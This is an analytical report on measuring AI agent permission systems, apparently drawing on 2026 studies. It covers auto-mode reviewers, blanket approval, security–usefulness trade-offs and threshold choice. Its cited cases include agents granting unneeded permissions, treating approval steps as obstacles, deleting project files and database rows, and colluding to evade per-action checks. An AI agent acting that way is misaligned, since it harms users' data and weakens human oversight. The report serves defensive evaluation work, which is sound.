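At Gusto, a business software company, about 10% of session transcripts since mid-May contained an auto mode denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure isn't enough to establish either claim, because it includes both correct and mistaken denials. At a false denial rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 independent reviewed actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken denial, so mistakes alone could explain the whole figure. If some of the transcripts came from sessions in other modes, where these denials can't occur,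 the rate within auto mode is higher than 10%.

The safety comparison is the most important of these results and the hardest to interpret. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones.

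Developers choose the mode to suit the job. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when he works on production infrastructure and checks each call by hand. Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. Manual sessions therefore probably include more work where a mistake can do serious damage, which would raise their rate of harm even if both methods were equally safe. Long overnight runs have the opposite effect, because they give auto mode sessions more opportunities to do harm. The gap also appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested, and a preference for manual review of production work is a weaker explanation for the gap in minor harm.

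The denominator is a separate problem. These are shares of flagged sessions, and the harm per ordinary session also depends on how often each kind is flagged:

serious harm per session = share of sessions flagged × share of flagged sessions with serious harm

If the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones (6.3 ÷ 2.4), auto mode has the higher rate of serious harm per session. If they flag both equally often, auto mode's rate is less than half of manual mode's. Publishing the two flagging rates would show which mode has the higher rate of serious harm.

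### What a randomized rollout would add

The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) reports that Anthropic made auto mode the default in stages, starting with some subscription plans in August and extending it to new terminal sessions on every plan from version 2.1.283. A company making such a change could choose at random which teams switch first. For a few weeks, the teams that had switched and those that had not would differ only by chance and by their default mode.

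To keep that advantage, analysts would have to compare the teams as assigned, so a developer who switches back to manual prompts for production work would still count in the auto mode group. Otherwise the riskiest work would again end up in the manual group. Assigning whole teams makes sense because one developer's extra pull requests take up a colleague's time.

Analysts should grade a random sample of all sessions as well as the flagged ones, and count changes that the team accepted and didn't later reverse. They should also remove denial messages from the transcripts before grading, because those messages reveal which mode the session used.

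Serious harm is rare, so the experiment would have to be large. If it occurs in one manual session in 1,000 and auto mode reduces that to 0.4 in 1,000, each group needs about 30,000 sessions for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Repeated sessions by the same people would increase that number. A large AI company could run this experiment. Most of its customers couldn't, but they could still randomize to measure completed work, which needs far fewer sessions.

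### When the agent answers the request itself

Some agents can answer permission requests themselves, without a person or a separate reviewer. For example, a phone agent setting an alarm may see a pop-up asking whether the clock app can use the microphone, and it can tap "Allow". *"Allow" to Achieve, Over-Privileged Inadvertently* (August 2026) tested how four models handle these pop-ups. The researchers used 67 tasks in five Android apps and inserted a pop-up at the third step. They ran each task once with a pop-up asking for a permission it needed and three times with pop-ups asking for permissions it didn't need.

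They then added one of two instructions. The short one told the agent to ask itself whether the task really required the permission. The strict one made it work through four steps and refuse anything not strictly necessary. Each cell gives the share of permissions granted with no added instruction, with the short one and with the strict one:

| Model | Necessary permissions granted | Unnecessary permissions granted |
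|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% → 94% → 32% | 69% → 23% → 0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 96% → 93% → 53% | 56% → 18% → 2% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 74% → 68% → 28% | 27% → 16% → 1% |
| GPT-5 | 68% → 35% → 16% | 26% → 3% → 0% |

The short instruction worked well for Gemini, removing 46 points of unnecessary grants and only 6 points of necessary ones. The strict instruction removed the remaining 23 points of unnecessary grants, but also another 62 points of necessary ones. For GPT-5, the short instruction removed more necessary grants (33 points) than unnecessary ones (23 points). A company that tests an instruction on only one model could therefore be badly wrong about its effect on another.

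The loss can sometimes be avoided. On eight calendar tasks, Doubao with a structured instruction granted all eight necessary permissions and none of the eight unnecessary ones, and Gemini did the same when the instruction included worked examples. But GPT-5 with the structured instruction granted only one of the eight necessary permissions, and these sets are too small to show which approach would work elsewhere.

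In the phone study, the model that decides whether to grant a permission is also the one trying to finish the task. Trębacz and colleagues cite this conflict as a reason to use a separate reviewer, since an agent under pressure to finish may treat an approval step as an obstacle. The phone study recommends exploring such a separation but didn't test it. It also counted taps on "Allow" without measuring whether tasks were finished, and denying a permission doesn't always prevent an agent from finishing. An alarm is useless if it can't send notifications, but an agent can look up a phone number even if the contacts app can't make calls. The study's expert reviewers disputed the contacts case.

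## Testing whether strict policies lead to blanket approval

Many people who build permission systems believe that strict policies backfire because tired users turn them off. Trębacz and colleagues write, without testing the claim, that approval requests in Codex frustrated users, some of whom switched to Full Access mode or wrote very broad rules. Jing and colleagues warn, also without a test, that repeated false denials may lead users to disable a guardrail or grant wider permissions.

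The hypothesis combines two claims:

1. More prompts or denials make users more likely to grant blanket approval.
2. Those blanket approvals remove more protection than the stricter policy added.

A strict policy can drive some users to blanket approval and still be the safer choice. If one user in 100 starts approving everything, but the policy stops twice as many dangerous actions as a looser one for the other 99, it protects users better overall. A test therefore has to measure both how many users switch to blanket approval and how many dangerous actions the policy still stops across all users.

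### When a stricter policy protects less

Let b be the share of risky actions that escape checking because of a blanket approval, and let c be the share of the remaining risky actions that the check catches. The policy then stops this share of all risky actions:

protection = (1 − b) × c

Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Policy | Catch rate (c) | Unchecked share (b) | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
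| Strict | 60% | 50% | 30% |
| Milder | 40% | 10% | 36% |

The strict policy catches more of what it checks, but half of the risky actions never reach it. With these catch rates, the two policies would catch the same share of risky actions if b were 40% under the strict one, since 0.6 × 0.6 is also 36%. The extra strictness would therefore do net harm only if it raised b from 10% to more than 40%. That is a large effect, so showing that many users grant blanket approval isn't enough to establish net harm.

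The catch rate must be measured on the actions users still check. Suppose half of the users catch every dangerous request and the other half catch 20%, for an average of 60%. If only the careless half switch to bypass mode, protection falls from 60% to 50%. Putting the old average into the formula would give 30%, overstating the loss as 30 percentage points instead of 10.

Blanket approval matters most when the check it bypasses is good at catching dangerous commands. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If a quarter of dangerous commands skipped a check like theirs, the share caught would fall by only 3.4 percentage points, to 10.2%. Anthropic's automatic reviewer caught 89% of the same commands, so if a quarter of them skipped it, the share caught would fall by about 22 points.

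The formula also assumes that nothing else stops an unchecked action. If a sandbox or a fixed list of forbidden actions still stops a share s of them, the formula becomes:

protection = (1 − b) × c + b × s

When s is 30%, the strict policy in the table stops 45% of risky actions and the milder one stops 39%, so the strict policy is now better. Here, c includes anything the sandbox stops. A tester therefore has to find out what protection users keep after they grant blanket approval.

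*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation in which each prompt in a ten-task session made the next approval more likely. The best policy depended on how strong the researchers assumed this fatigue to be. They conclude that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts are the important ones. Standing permissions had no effect because the simulation used AgentDojo tasks, none of which repeats a similar action. Studying blanket approval requires tasks in which the same kind of request recurs.

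### How common blanket approval is

The best figures come from Anthropic, which published them for Claude Code as of June 2026. Each one counts something different:

| Share | What it counts | Why it differs from b |
|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | Some rules may be narrow |
| 62% | Users who had ever used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command | One click on one harmless command is enough |
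| 25% | Interactive sessions that started in bypass mode | Frequent users count more, and later switches don't count |

Anthropic reports that 5% of the rules allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed any command for a programming language, such as Python. The second kind is almost as permissive, because a Python program can delete or upload files.

Anthropic doesn't say what the 5% and 43% are shares of. If they are shares of all active command-line users, 48% of users had a rule that allowed almost anything to run, but if they are shares of the people who had written a rule, about 24% of users did. The higher figure fits the wording better, since 5% and 43% add up to nearly the whole 49.5%. Anthropic also reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

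The 25% is a share of sessions, not of users. If 10% of users always worked in bypass mode and each ran three times as many sessions as other users, they would account for a quarter of all sessions.

Codex users write similar rules. Trębacz and colleagues found that a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had permanently allowed a command that starts a second copy of Codex with all its checks turned off.

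A broad rule doesn't always leave the user unprotected. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), a social science study, includes its researchers' Claude Code settings, which allowed every shell command but also turned on the sandbox, blocked web access and denied access to files that hold login keys. Anthropic's count of users who allow any shell command would presumably include these researchers, despite these limits. Some of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues interviewed also gave blanket approval while keeping certain tools, commands or credentials off limits.

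### Why session shares are a poor stand-in for b

The 25% would be the right value for b in the formula only if bypass sessions contained as many risky actions as other sessions and users had no other way to skip the check.

If 25% of sessions use bypass mode, their share of all risky actions depends on how people use it. If bypass sessions are long overnight runs with four times as many risky actions per session as other sessions, they would contain 57% of all risky actions. If people instead use bypass mode mainly for small experiments, with a tenth as many risky actions per session as other sessions, the share would be about 3%.

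Sessions that start in another mode can also contain unchecked actions, because the user may have written a broad allow rule or switch modes later. But someone who counts the rules in settings files will overestimate how many actions now escape review, because Claude Code's auto mode ignores rules broad enough to run any code but leaves them in the file.

Risky actions are also rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify about a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An average over all actions is therefore a poor measure of whether anyone checked the risky ones. A tester should sample risky actions and determine whether the user's settings at the time would have triggered a check on each one.

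### What reports of damaged files add

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The rest described attacks that someone had demonstrated or weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 of the 290.

These 80 reports, or 28%, show that blanket approval contributes to real problems, but to measure how much it raises the risk, we would need to know how many sessions ran with and without it. Comparing the 28% with the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start in bypass mode can't show whether bypass mode adds risk, because the reports cover 13 products and a much longer period, and people choose which problems to report. Someone who turned off the protection may blame themselves and be less likely to report a problem than someone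 whose protection failed. Most of the reports (205) came from GitHub issues, where users tell developers about faults.

One report describes the chain of events in the hypothesis. A Cursor user wanted the agent to clean up duplicate files, so they turned off a setting that protected files from deletion. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The researchers also write that repeated requests to rerun commands outside a sandbox push people to disable the sandbox completely. These cases show that what the hypothesis describes does happen, but they can't show how often, because users who put up with the restriction and avoided an accident had nothing to report.

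### Whether prompts are the cause

Companies that sell automatic reviewers tend to blame blanket approval on permission prompts. Anthropic, for instance, says that Gusto adopted auto mode because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing checks. This may well be true, but people also have other reasons to grant blanket approval.

One explanation is that the agent is working somewhere it can do little damage. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends bypass mode only for isolated containers or virtual machines that the user can throw away. A developer who follows this advice counts toward the 25% but has replaced the prompts with another form of protection. Anthropic doesn't report how many bypass sessions ran in such places. The handbook also says that a project's settings can't switch bypass mode on, so downloading someone else's project doesn't start users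 in it.

People may also grant more freedom as they get better at using the agent. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750. The experienced users had seen more prompts, but they had also learned what the agent does well and how to set it up. Anthropic notes that the default required manual approval, so part of the increase may come from people adjusting the product to suit them.

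The most experienced users were probably different from the start. The study covered people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published it five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions ran about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have wanted more automation from the first week. To separate the effect of experience from this kind of selection, Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time.

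Experienced users may also supervise differently. They interrupted Claude in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users, where a turn is the work between a user message and the agent's next stop. Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, so a fall in approvals doesn't necessarily mean less oversight.

This is a good explanation for much of the change, but interrupting can't fully replace a permission check. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). In another 17% of cases, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. None of the five most common reasons was specifically about stopping a dangerous action, although "doing too much" might include some. An interruption also has to come in time. A user can stop an agent halfway through rewriting a program, but deleting a folder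 may take less than a second. The higher interruption rate could also come from longer or harder turns, which give users more opportunities to interrupt.

Some people want the agent to work while they are away, and for them even one prompt is too many. Trębacz and colleagues say that Codex's default restrictions often made long background sessions impossible. If most blanket approval comes from these users, cutting prompts from 20 to five would barely reduce blanket approval, while cutting them from one to zero might reduce it a lot. Researchers who compared only 20 prompts with five would then wrongly conclude that the number of prompts doesn't affect blanket approval.

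The design of the prompt could also matter. In one case from the file-damage study, a user asked Codex to replace one word in one file. The approval prompt included an option to never be asked again about "sed -i", a command that can edit any file the agent can reach. A user who clicks it may only want to get on with the task. Offering a narrower rule could prevent such broad approval without reducing the number of prompts.

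Some evidence also suggests that people don't want blanket approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22.4% of respondents refused to give it and preferred to be asked each time. In Yan's experiment, only 10 of the 140 standing rules that participants wrote were "allow" rules. However, participants wrote these rules before the agent had interrupted them, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Offering the same choice again after a week of prompts would be more informative.

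### Windows Vista

Microsoft faced a similar problem with User Account Control (UAC), which it introduced in Windows Vista. UAC asked for approval before a program or user changed something that affected the whole computer. CRN's *Microsoft Exec* (2008) quotes David Cross, who helped develop UAC, as saying that Microsoft added it "to annoy users". The company wanted people to stop using administrator accounts and software makers to stop requiring them.

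Vista's UAC prompts became notorious. In Microsoft's *What Percentage of Consumers Have UAC Enabled on Windows Vista?* (2008), an employee disputes a magazine editor's claim that most users turned UAC off "after mere moments". Cross said the same year that internal research showed 88% of Vista users had UAC turned on, according to CRN.

This is evidence against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which most users give up on an annoying policy. It's weaker evidence about agents, because Vista users saw far fewer prompts (none in 66% of sessions) than a coding agent's user, who may see dozens a day. Vista's off switch was also hard to find, whereas a Claude Code user can start in bypass mode by adding one option to a command. If the 88% included office computers on which employees couldn't change the setting, the share would be lower among people who had a choice.

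Most people kept the prompts on but got little benefit from them. In *User Account Control*, a 2008 post on Microsoft's engineering blog, Fathi reported that people using administrator accounts at home approved 89% of prompts in the original Vista and 91% after its first major update. In one laboratory study, only 13% of participants could explain specifically why a prompt had appeared. In the formula, b was probably small for Vista, but c may have been small too.

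The approval rate didn't fall when prompts became less common. The share of sessions with at least one prompt dropped from 50% in Vista's first months to 33% after the update. If fewer prompts had made people much more selective, we might expect more refusals. But software makers had also fixed many programs by then, so the mix of requests had changed.

The number of programs and tasks that triggered a prompt fell from 775,312 to 168,149, a drop of 78%. Fathi attributes this largely to software makers removing unnecessary demands for administrator rights, though people also install less new software as a computer gets older. A short experiment on users would miss the software makers' fixes, which were a benefit of strictness.

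Microsoft came closer to testing the hypothesis while it was developing Windows 7. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a comparison in which half of a group of ordinary users had the strict setting, which always prompted them. The other half had a milder setting, which prompted them when programs tried to change the computer but not when users changed Windows settings themselves. People found the prompts irritating when they saw more than two in a session, which happened in about 15% of sessions under the strict setting and 4% under the milder one. Microsoft found no meaningful difference in how many computers picked up malware.

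The extra prompts therefore caused more irritation without a detectable gain in security. However, DeVaan doesn't give the group sizes, and malware infections may have been too rare to reveal a difference. He also points out that clever malware avoids actions that trigger a prompt, which would make the two settings equally ineffective against it. He doesn't say whether Microsoft assigned people at random. Nor does he report how many people in each group lowered their setting, which would have directly tested the first claim in the hypothesis.

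Windows Vista let users choose only between "always notify" and "never notify". Microsoft's *User Account Control (UAC)* describes four levels in Windows 7, ranging between those extremes, that users could choose from a control panel. Microsoft made a milder level than "always notify" the default, so users who found the strict setting unbearable could keep some of the protection.

### Android permissions

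Before 2015, Android required blanket approval. A user had to accept every permission an app requested or not install it. Later versions prompt the user when an app first needs something sensitive, such as the camera, and let the user refuse that one request.

The 2012 study by Felt and colleagues found that few users paid attention to the old installation screens or understood them. Salerno and colleagues cite research showing that people's willingness to share data with an Android app depends on the situation, which a single choice at installation can't reflect. These findings suggest that users who accepted every permission often didn't want to grant them all. They don't show that stricter prompts lead people to grant broader permissions, because the old system gave users no narrower option.

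### Randomizing how often the agent asks

The most direct test would randomly assign new users to see more or fewer prompts for routine actions, such as running a project's tests. Both groups should get the same prompts for risky actions, so that the experiment doesn't remove any checks on dangerous ones. Both should also have the same bypass mode and "don't ask again" buttons.

Researchers could then test the two claims separately. For the first, they would compare the share of people in each group who grant blanket approval. If 20% do so within a month in one group and 25% in the other, each group would need about 1,100 people for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

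The researchers could test the second claim with intercepted test actions like those described in the section on confirmation prompts. A test action counts as missed if the user's settings would have let it through without a check. The share stopped in each group directly estimates (1 − b) × c, so the researchers don't have to measure b and c separately. They should compare people by the group they were first assigned to, including those who turn the policy off, as in the randomized rollout described earlier.

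The researchers should measure the effects of denials separately from those of prompts. A user can answer a prompt and carry on, but after a denial may have to change a rule, as the Cursor user did, before the agent can take the forbidden action. False denials could therefore cause more blanket approval than the same number of prompts. The researchers should also record who stops using the agent, because someone who moves to a less strict competitor has escaped the policy too but won't appear in the first product's bypass figures.

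### Counting prompts before the first broad rule

A company could use its existing logs to count how many prompts each person answered before first granting blanket approval, either by writing a broad rule or by using bypass mode. For each prompt number, it would then calculate what share of the people who hadn't yet granted blanket approval did so next. The calculation should include people who never grant it, up to their last recorded prompt, because leaving them out would make blanket approval look faster and more common than it is.

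More prompts can lead to more blanket approval because users get tired, or just because they have more chances to click "don't ask again". Measuring the chance of a click at each prompt would help to separate the two explanations. Suppose every prompt has the button and the chance is always 1%. About 39% of users will have clicked at least once after 50 prompts (1 − 0.99⁵⁰), and 63% after 100, even though nobody is getting tired. The company could fix this by offering narrower rules or removing the button. If the chance instead rises from 1% at the tenth prompt to 5% at the hundredth, fatigue is a more likely explanation, and the company should ask less often.

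Logs can't rule out other explanations for blanket approval, because people who see many prompts also do different work from people who see few. Comparing the same person before and after a sudden burst of prompts, such as one caused by a software update, would be more convincing.

### Comparing users around a change of default

Anthropic's change of default on August 14, 2026 created a useful comparison. From then on, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. Auto mode was still opt-in at first for Enterprise customers and for people who used Claude Code through the developer interface or a cloud provider.

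If prompts cause blanket approval, bypass use should have fallen on the plans that switched, compared with those that didn't. Suppose bypass sessions fell from 25% to 15% on the plans that switched and from 22% to 20% on the others. The estimated effect would be a drop of eight percentage points, because two of the ten points might have happened anyway. (These numbers are invented, apart from the starting 25%.)

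This calculation assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Large companies and individual subscribers may not have, especially if broad rules are spreading as fast as Anthropic reports. Analysts should first check that the two groups changed by similar amounts in the months before August. They also have limited time to compare the groups, because Anthropic planned to switch the remaining plans within about a month.

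The switch changed more than the number of prompts. Anthropic asked some users who had already chosen a default whether they wanted auto mode, and being asked may have led some to leave bypass mode. Users also gained an automatic reviewer, which they may have trusted more than their own responses to prompts. A fall in bypass use would therefore show that offering auto mode keeps more people under some kind of check, but not that fewer prompts were the reason. Counting new allow rules would be even less reliable, since auto mode gives users less reason to write them.

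Cursor made a similar change that avoids some of these problems. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the company made its automatic reviewer the default for new users, while existing users had to turn it on. Cursor could compare people who joined in the weeks just before and after the change, following each person for the same length of time. Neither group would have habits or settings from earlier use of the product, and people who joined a few days apart are probably similar. The comparison would still combine the effect of fewer prompts with the effect of having a reviewer, and a launch announcement could attract a different kind of customer.

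## Plotting the security–usefulness frontier and choosing a point on it

A stricter policy usually stops more attacks and also more legitimate work. Plotting several policies on one chart shows which are worth considering. To choose among those, a company has to decide how many wrongful denials it would accept to stop one more attack, and estimate how users will react to the denials.

### Drawing the plot

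Each policy is one point on the plot. The horizontal axis shows usefulness, such as the share of legitimate requests the policy allows, and the vertical axis shows protection, such as the share of attacks it stops. If one policy is at least as good as another on both measures and better on at least one, the tester can discard the worse one. The remaining policies form the security–usefulness frontier.

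Besides the AgentDojo test, Ali and colleagues ran several policies on 2,000 synthetic requests to a company's software. Of these, 1,093 were attacks, 555 were legitimate requests that a correct policy would permit, and 352 came from honest users but broke a company rule.

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| Role rules | 67.43% | 0% |
| Role and tenant rules | 72.28% | 0% |
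| Those rules, a trust rule and a risk threshold | 74.57% | 4.68% |
| All of the above and a credential check | 75.30% | 4.68% |

Role rules limit each user to certain tools and data. The tenant rule keeps one customer's agent away from another customer's data. The second policy beats the first and the fourth beats the third, so only the second and fourth are on the frontier. Choosing between them is a trade-off, because the fourth stops 33 more attacks but denies 26 legitimate requests.

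The zeros in the table are partly a matter of definition. Ali and colleagues counted a request as legitimate only if it obeyed the role rules, so those rules could never wrongly deny a legitimate request. At a real company, some of the 352 excluded requests would be necessary work that an out-of-date role rule blocked. All four policies include the role rules, so counting those requests as legitimate would make all four look less useful.

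A policy that performs worse than another can still be worth combining with it. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, compared two systems for detecting network break-ins. One was better at every setting, yet using both cut the expected cost by almost half compared with using the better one alone. That result assumes the two systems make independent mistakes. Anthropic's testers and automatic reviewer, however, tended to miss the same commands, so combining them barely helped.

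Some researchers also join the frontier points with straight lines. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which plots agents by accuracy and cost, does so because choosing between two agents at random for each task gives average results between theirs. Choosing between permission policies at random is risky for security, however, because an attacker can keep retrying a denied request until the more lenient policy applies. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* also plots the option of using no agent. A plot of permission policies should likewise include the two trivial ones, allowing everything and denying everything.

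Points that lie below the lines should stay on the plot. *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) found that on one benchmark, only 6 of the 15 frontier points could be the best choice for someone trading quality against cost at a fixed rate. The other nine could still suit someone with a firm limit on quality or cost.

### Showing uncertainty

An interval around each point can make two policies look more alike than they are. In the table, the 95% interval for attacks stopped is 69.6% to 74.9% for the second policy and 71.9% to 77.1% for the third. These intervals overlap, but both policies were tested on the same requests, and the third stopped every attack the second did plus 25 more. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.5 to 3.2 percentage points, and the third policy also stopped more attacks in all ten sets of requests that Ali and colleagues generated. A plot should therefore come with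 intervals for the differences between policies.

Intervals matter for false denials too. Ali and colleagues describe the third policy's risk threshold as the strictest they tested that kept false denials below 5%. With 26 denials in 555 requests, the true rate could plausibly be from 3.2% to 6.8%, although the average over the ten sets was 4.3%. A threshold chosen because it did well on some requests will tend to score better on those requests than on new ones. It's better to choose the threshold on one set and report its results on another.

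### Points that can't share a plot

Two points are comparable only if they come from the same model, tasks and attacks. In the *AutoDojo* results given earlier, Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence completed more clean tasks than GPT-4o mini with Progent, and fewer attacks succeeded. Plotting these results together would make having no defence look better than Progent, but only because Claude Haiku is the stronger model.

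Changing the tasks can move a point just as far. On AgentDojo, the gateway built by Ali and colleagues blocked 99% of scorable attack attempts in office software and 66% in travel, while allowing every legitimate task in both. The type of attack also matters. In *ORBIT*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) found that checks on individual actions cut the attack success of a single compromised agent by 60 percentage points but gave no measurable protection against agents that colluded.

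How failures are counted can change which policy looks better. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) compares a system that stops agents from approving their own actions with a model that approves its own. The system let through 7.7% of attempts to get around the rules, compared with 89.8% for the model, and failed to carry out 11.1% of legitimate cases. The model failed on 12.0% of individual attempts at legitimate cases, but on 3.3% of cases when the researchers took a majority vote over five attempts. The system looks better on both measures if the 12.0% is plotted, but looks more secure and less useful than the model if the 3.3% is plotted. The researchers also tested the two on different samples, and they decline to claim a matched comparison.

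### Adding approvals

A plot of security against usefulness leaves out the work of the people who answer permission prompts. Fernandez (2026), in *Agent Control Protocol*, tested five settings of a policy that can approve a request, deny it or send it to a person. The share of the 20 test requests that the policy denied or sent to a person rose from 60% at the loosest setting to 75% at the strictest. None of the settings denied a request that the default setting approved, so a plot that counted only such denials would show no loss of usefulness.

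A tester can add a third axis for approvals per completed task, or draw a separate plot for each approval budget, such as none, one per task and no limit. The budget can change which design completes more tasks. When Kolluri and colleagues ran their designs with OpenAI's o4-mini, Fides completed 75.7% of tasks with unlimited approvals and Prudentia completed 73.2%, but Prudentia completed more when no approvals were allowed. With o3-mini, Prudentia completed more under both budgets.

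If a study didn't record approvals, nobody can work out afterwards which policies were beaten by others. *PACE* (2026) had the same problem with costs when it compared teams of agents with other methods. The other method was at least as accurate in 74% of 474 comparisons, but *PACE* could confirm that it was also no more expensive in only 11%, mainly because most of the data didn't include costs.

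### What each step of strictness buys

The third policy in the table gives every request a risk score from 0 to 100 and denies those above a threshold, so a lower threshold is stricter. The score combines signs of prompt injection, the user's behaviour, the sensitivity of the target and how much the system trusts the request's source. Ali and colleagues tried six thresholds. The last three columns, calculated from their results, compare each threshold with the one above it.

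| Threshold | Attacks stopped | Legitimate requests denied | Extra attacks stopped | Extra false denials | False denials per extra attack stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 73.65% | 3.60% | | | |
| 75 | 74.57% | 4.68% | 10 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 60 | 82.98% | 18.56% | 92 | 77 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 91.67% | 37.66% | 95 | 106 | 1.1 |
| 40 | 97.99% | 62.16% | 69 | 136 | 2.0 |
| 25 | 99.91% | 89.91% | 21 | 154 | 7.3 |

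Each further step adds more false denials per attack stopped. Ali and colleagues say that an operator should move from 75 to 60 if one successful attack matters more than about 0.84 false denials (77 ÷ 92). That figure holds only where attacks outnumber legitimate requests two to one, as they do here.

Real traffic is very different. *The Price of Safety* (2026), a study of defences for agents' memories, points out that attacks on agents are rare, while a defence's drawbacks affect everything the agent does. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 requests are dangerous. Moving from 75 to 60 would then stop about eight more attacks and deny about 13,900 more legitimate requests, or roughly 1,650 false denials per additional attack stopped.

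The requests were also synthetic. Ali and colleagues drew many of the requests' attributes at random, including the user-behaviour score, so that score added only noise. The sweep is a good example of how to analyse a threshold, but another company's risk score could produce a much better or worse curve.

### The expected-loss rule

Ulvila and Gaffney recommend choosing the setting with the lowest expected cost. For a permission policy, let p be the share of requests that are dangerous. The expected loss per request is:

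loss = p × miss rate × harm + (1 − p) × false denial rate × cost of a denial

Here "harm" is the average damage from a dangerous request that gets through. Moving from 75 to 60 lowers the miss rate by 8.42 percentage points and raises the false denial rate by 13.87 points. It therefore pays only if:

p × 0.0842 × harm > (1 − p) × 0.1387 × cost of a denial

Dividing both sides by 0.0842 gives:

p × harm > 1.65 × (1 − p) × cost of a denial

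If p is 0.001, the stricter setting is worthwhile only if the average successful attack does more than about 1,650 times as much damage as a false denial costs. If a false denial wastes $2 of somebody's time, that is about $3,300 of damage. The threshold rises with each later step, to about 2,200 times the cost of a denial for moving from 60 to 50, 3,900 times for 50 to 40, and 14,400 times for 40 to 25.

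When attacks are rare, most denials block honest users, even if the policy is fairly accurate. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* argues for this reason that false alarms are the limiting factor in a detector's performance. With p at 0.001, about one in 64 denials would stop an attack at a threshold of 75, and about one in 224 at a threshold of 60. A user who notices the policy only when it denies something would have good reason to think it was broken.

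The expected-loss rule also shows why simple policies belong on the plot. The role and tenant rules alone stop 72.28% of attacks with no false denials. The best policy depends on the ratio of p × harm to (1 − p) × cost of a denial. The role and tenant rules beat the threshold of 75 when this ratio is below about 2.05, and the threshold of 60 beats 75 when it is above 1.65. These ranges cover every case, so 75 is never the best choice under the expected-loss rule, although Ali and colleagues used it for their main results.

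Choosing at random between the simple rules and the threshold of 60, in proportions that match the false denial rate of the threshold of 75, would stop only 0.4 percentage points more attacks than the threshold of 75. Part of the problem is the trust rule, which denies delegated requests from sources the system doesn't trust enough. It stopped 15 attacks and wrongly denied 20 requests, whereas the threshold of 75 stopped another 10 attacks with only six more false denials. Keeping the threshold and dropping the trust rule might be better than either policy, but Ali and colleagues don't report that combination.

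### Where the rule is fragile

Few companies know p. Ulvila and Gaffney could use 43 intrusions in 660,000 network sessions, but those figures came from a test that simulated the traffic at an air force base. A company that has never detected an attack on its agents may have had none or may have missed them all.

The best threshold can depend heavily on this guess. Suppose harm is 10,000 times as bad as a denial. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, the simple rules have the lowest expected loss. If one in 500 is dangerous, the best threshold is 25, which denies 90% of legitimate requests. A threshold of 60 is best only if p is between about 1 in 5,800 and 1 in 4,600, so it would be hard to defend with a guess that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

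Attackers also react to the policy. Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006) point out in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* that attackers can attack more often, disguise their attacks or deliberately set off false alarms. If attackers learned to get half of the 92 extra requests past the threshold of 60, the harm needed to justify that threshold would double to about 3,300 times the cost of a denial. Cárdenas and colleagues recommend comparing systems by their expected cost under the worst attacks considered plausible. This is safer than trusting one estimate, but somebody still has to decide what is plausible, and a very pessimistic range will favour very strict settings.

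An average based on past attacks can also miss rare catastrophes. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 successful attacks each do as much damage as 100 false denials, and the other does as much as 10 million. The average harm is then about 10,100 false denials, nearly all of it from that one attack. With p at 0.001, a company that had seen only the ordinary attacks would choose the simple rules, while one that knew about the catastrophe would choose a threshold of 40 and deny 62% of legitimate requests.

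Denials also vary in how much they reduce the agent's usefulness. One denial may make the agent retry, while the third in a row stops a Claude Code session. If following the rule means denying 90% of legitimate requests, the agent will finish hardly anything and shouldn't do that job under that policy.

### Fixed prohibitions and weighing costs

In the catastrophe example, a specific prohibition is a better remedy than a tighter threshold for every request. If the catastrophe is an agent emptying the company's main account, a fixed limit on payments would prevent it without affecting most other requests. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends checking requests against such prohibitions first, then against the rules that allow low-risk actions, and sending the rest to a person.

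The case for fixed prohibitions is strongest where a company couldn't recover from the harm, or where the harm would fall on people who gain nothing from the agent's work. Ordinary code can enforce a payment limit without an estimate of p, and the limit holds no matter how persuasive an email is. A prohibition also spares users a prompt that they would probably approve.

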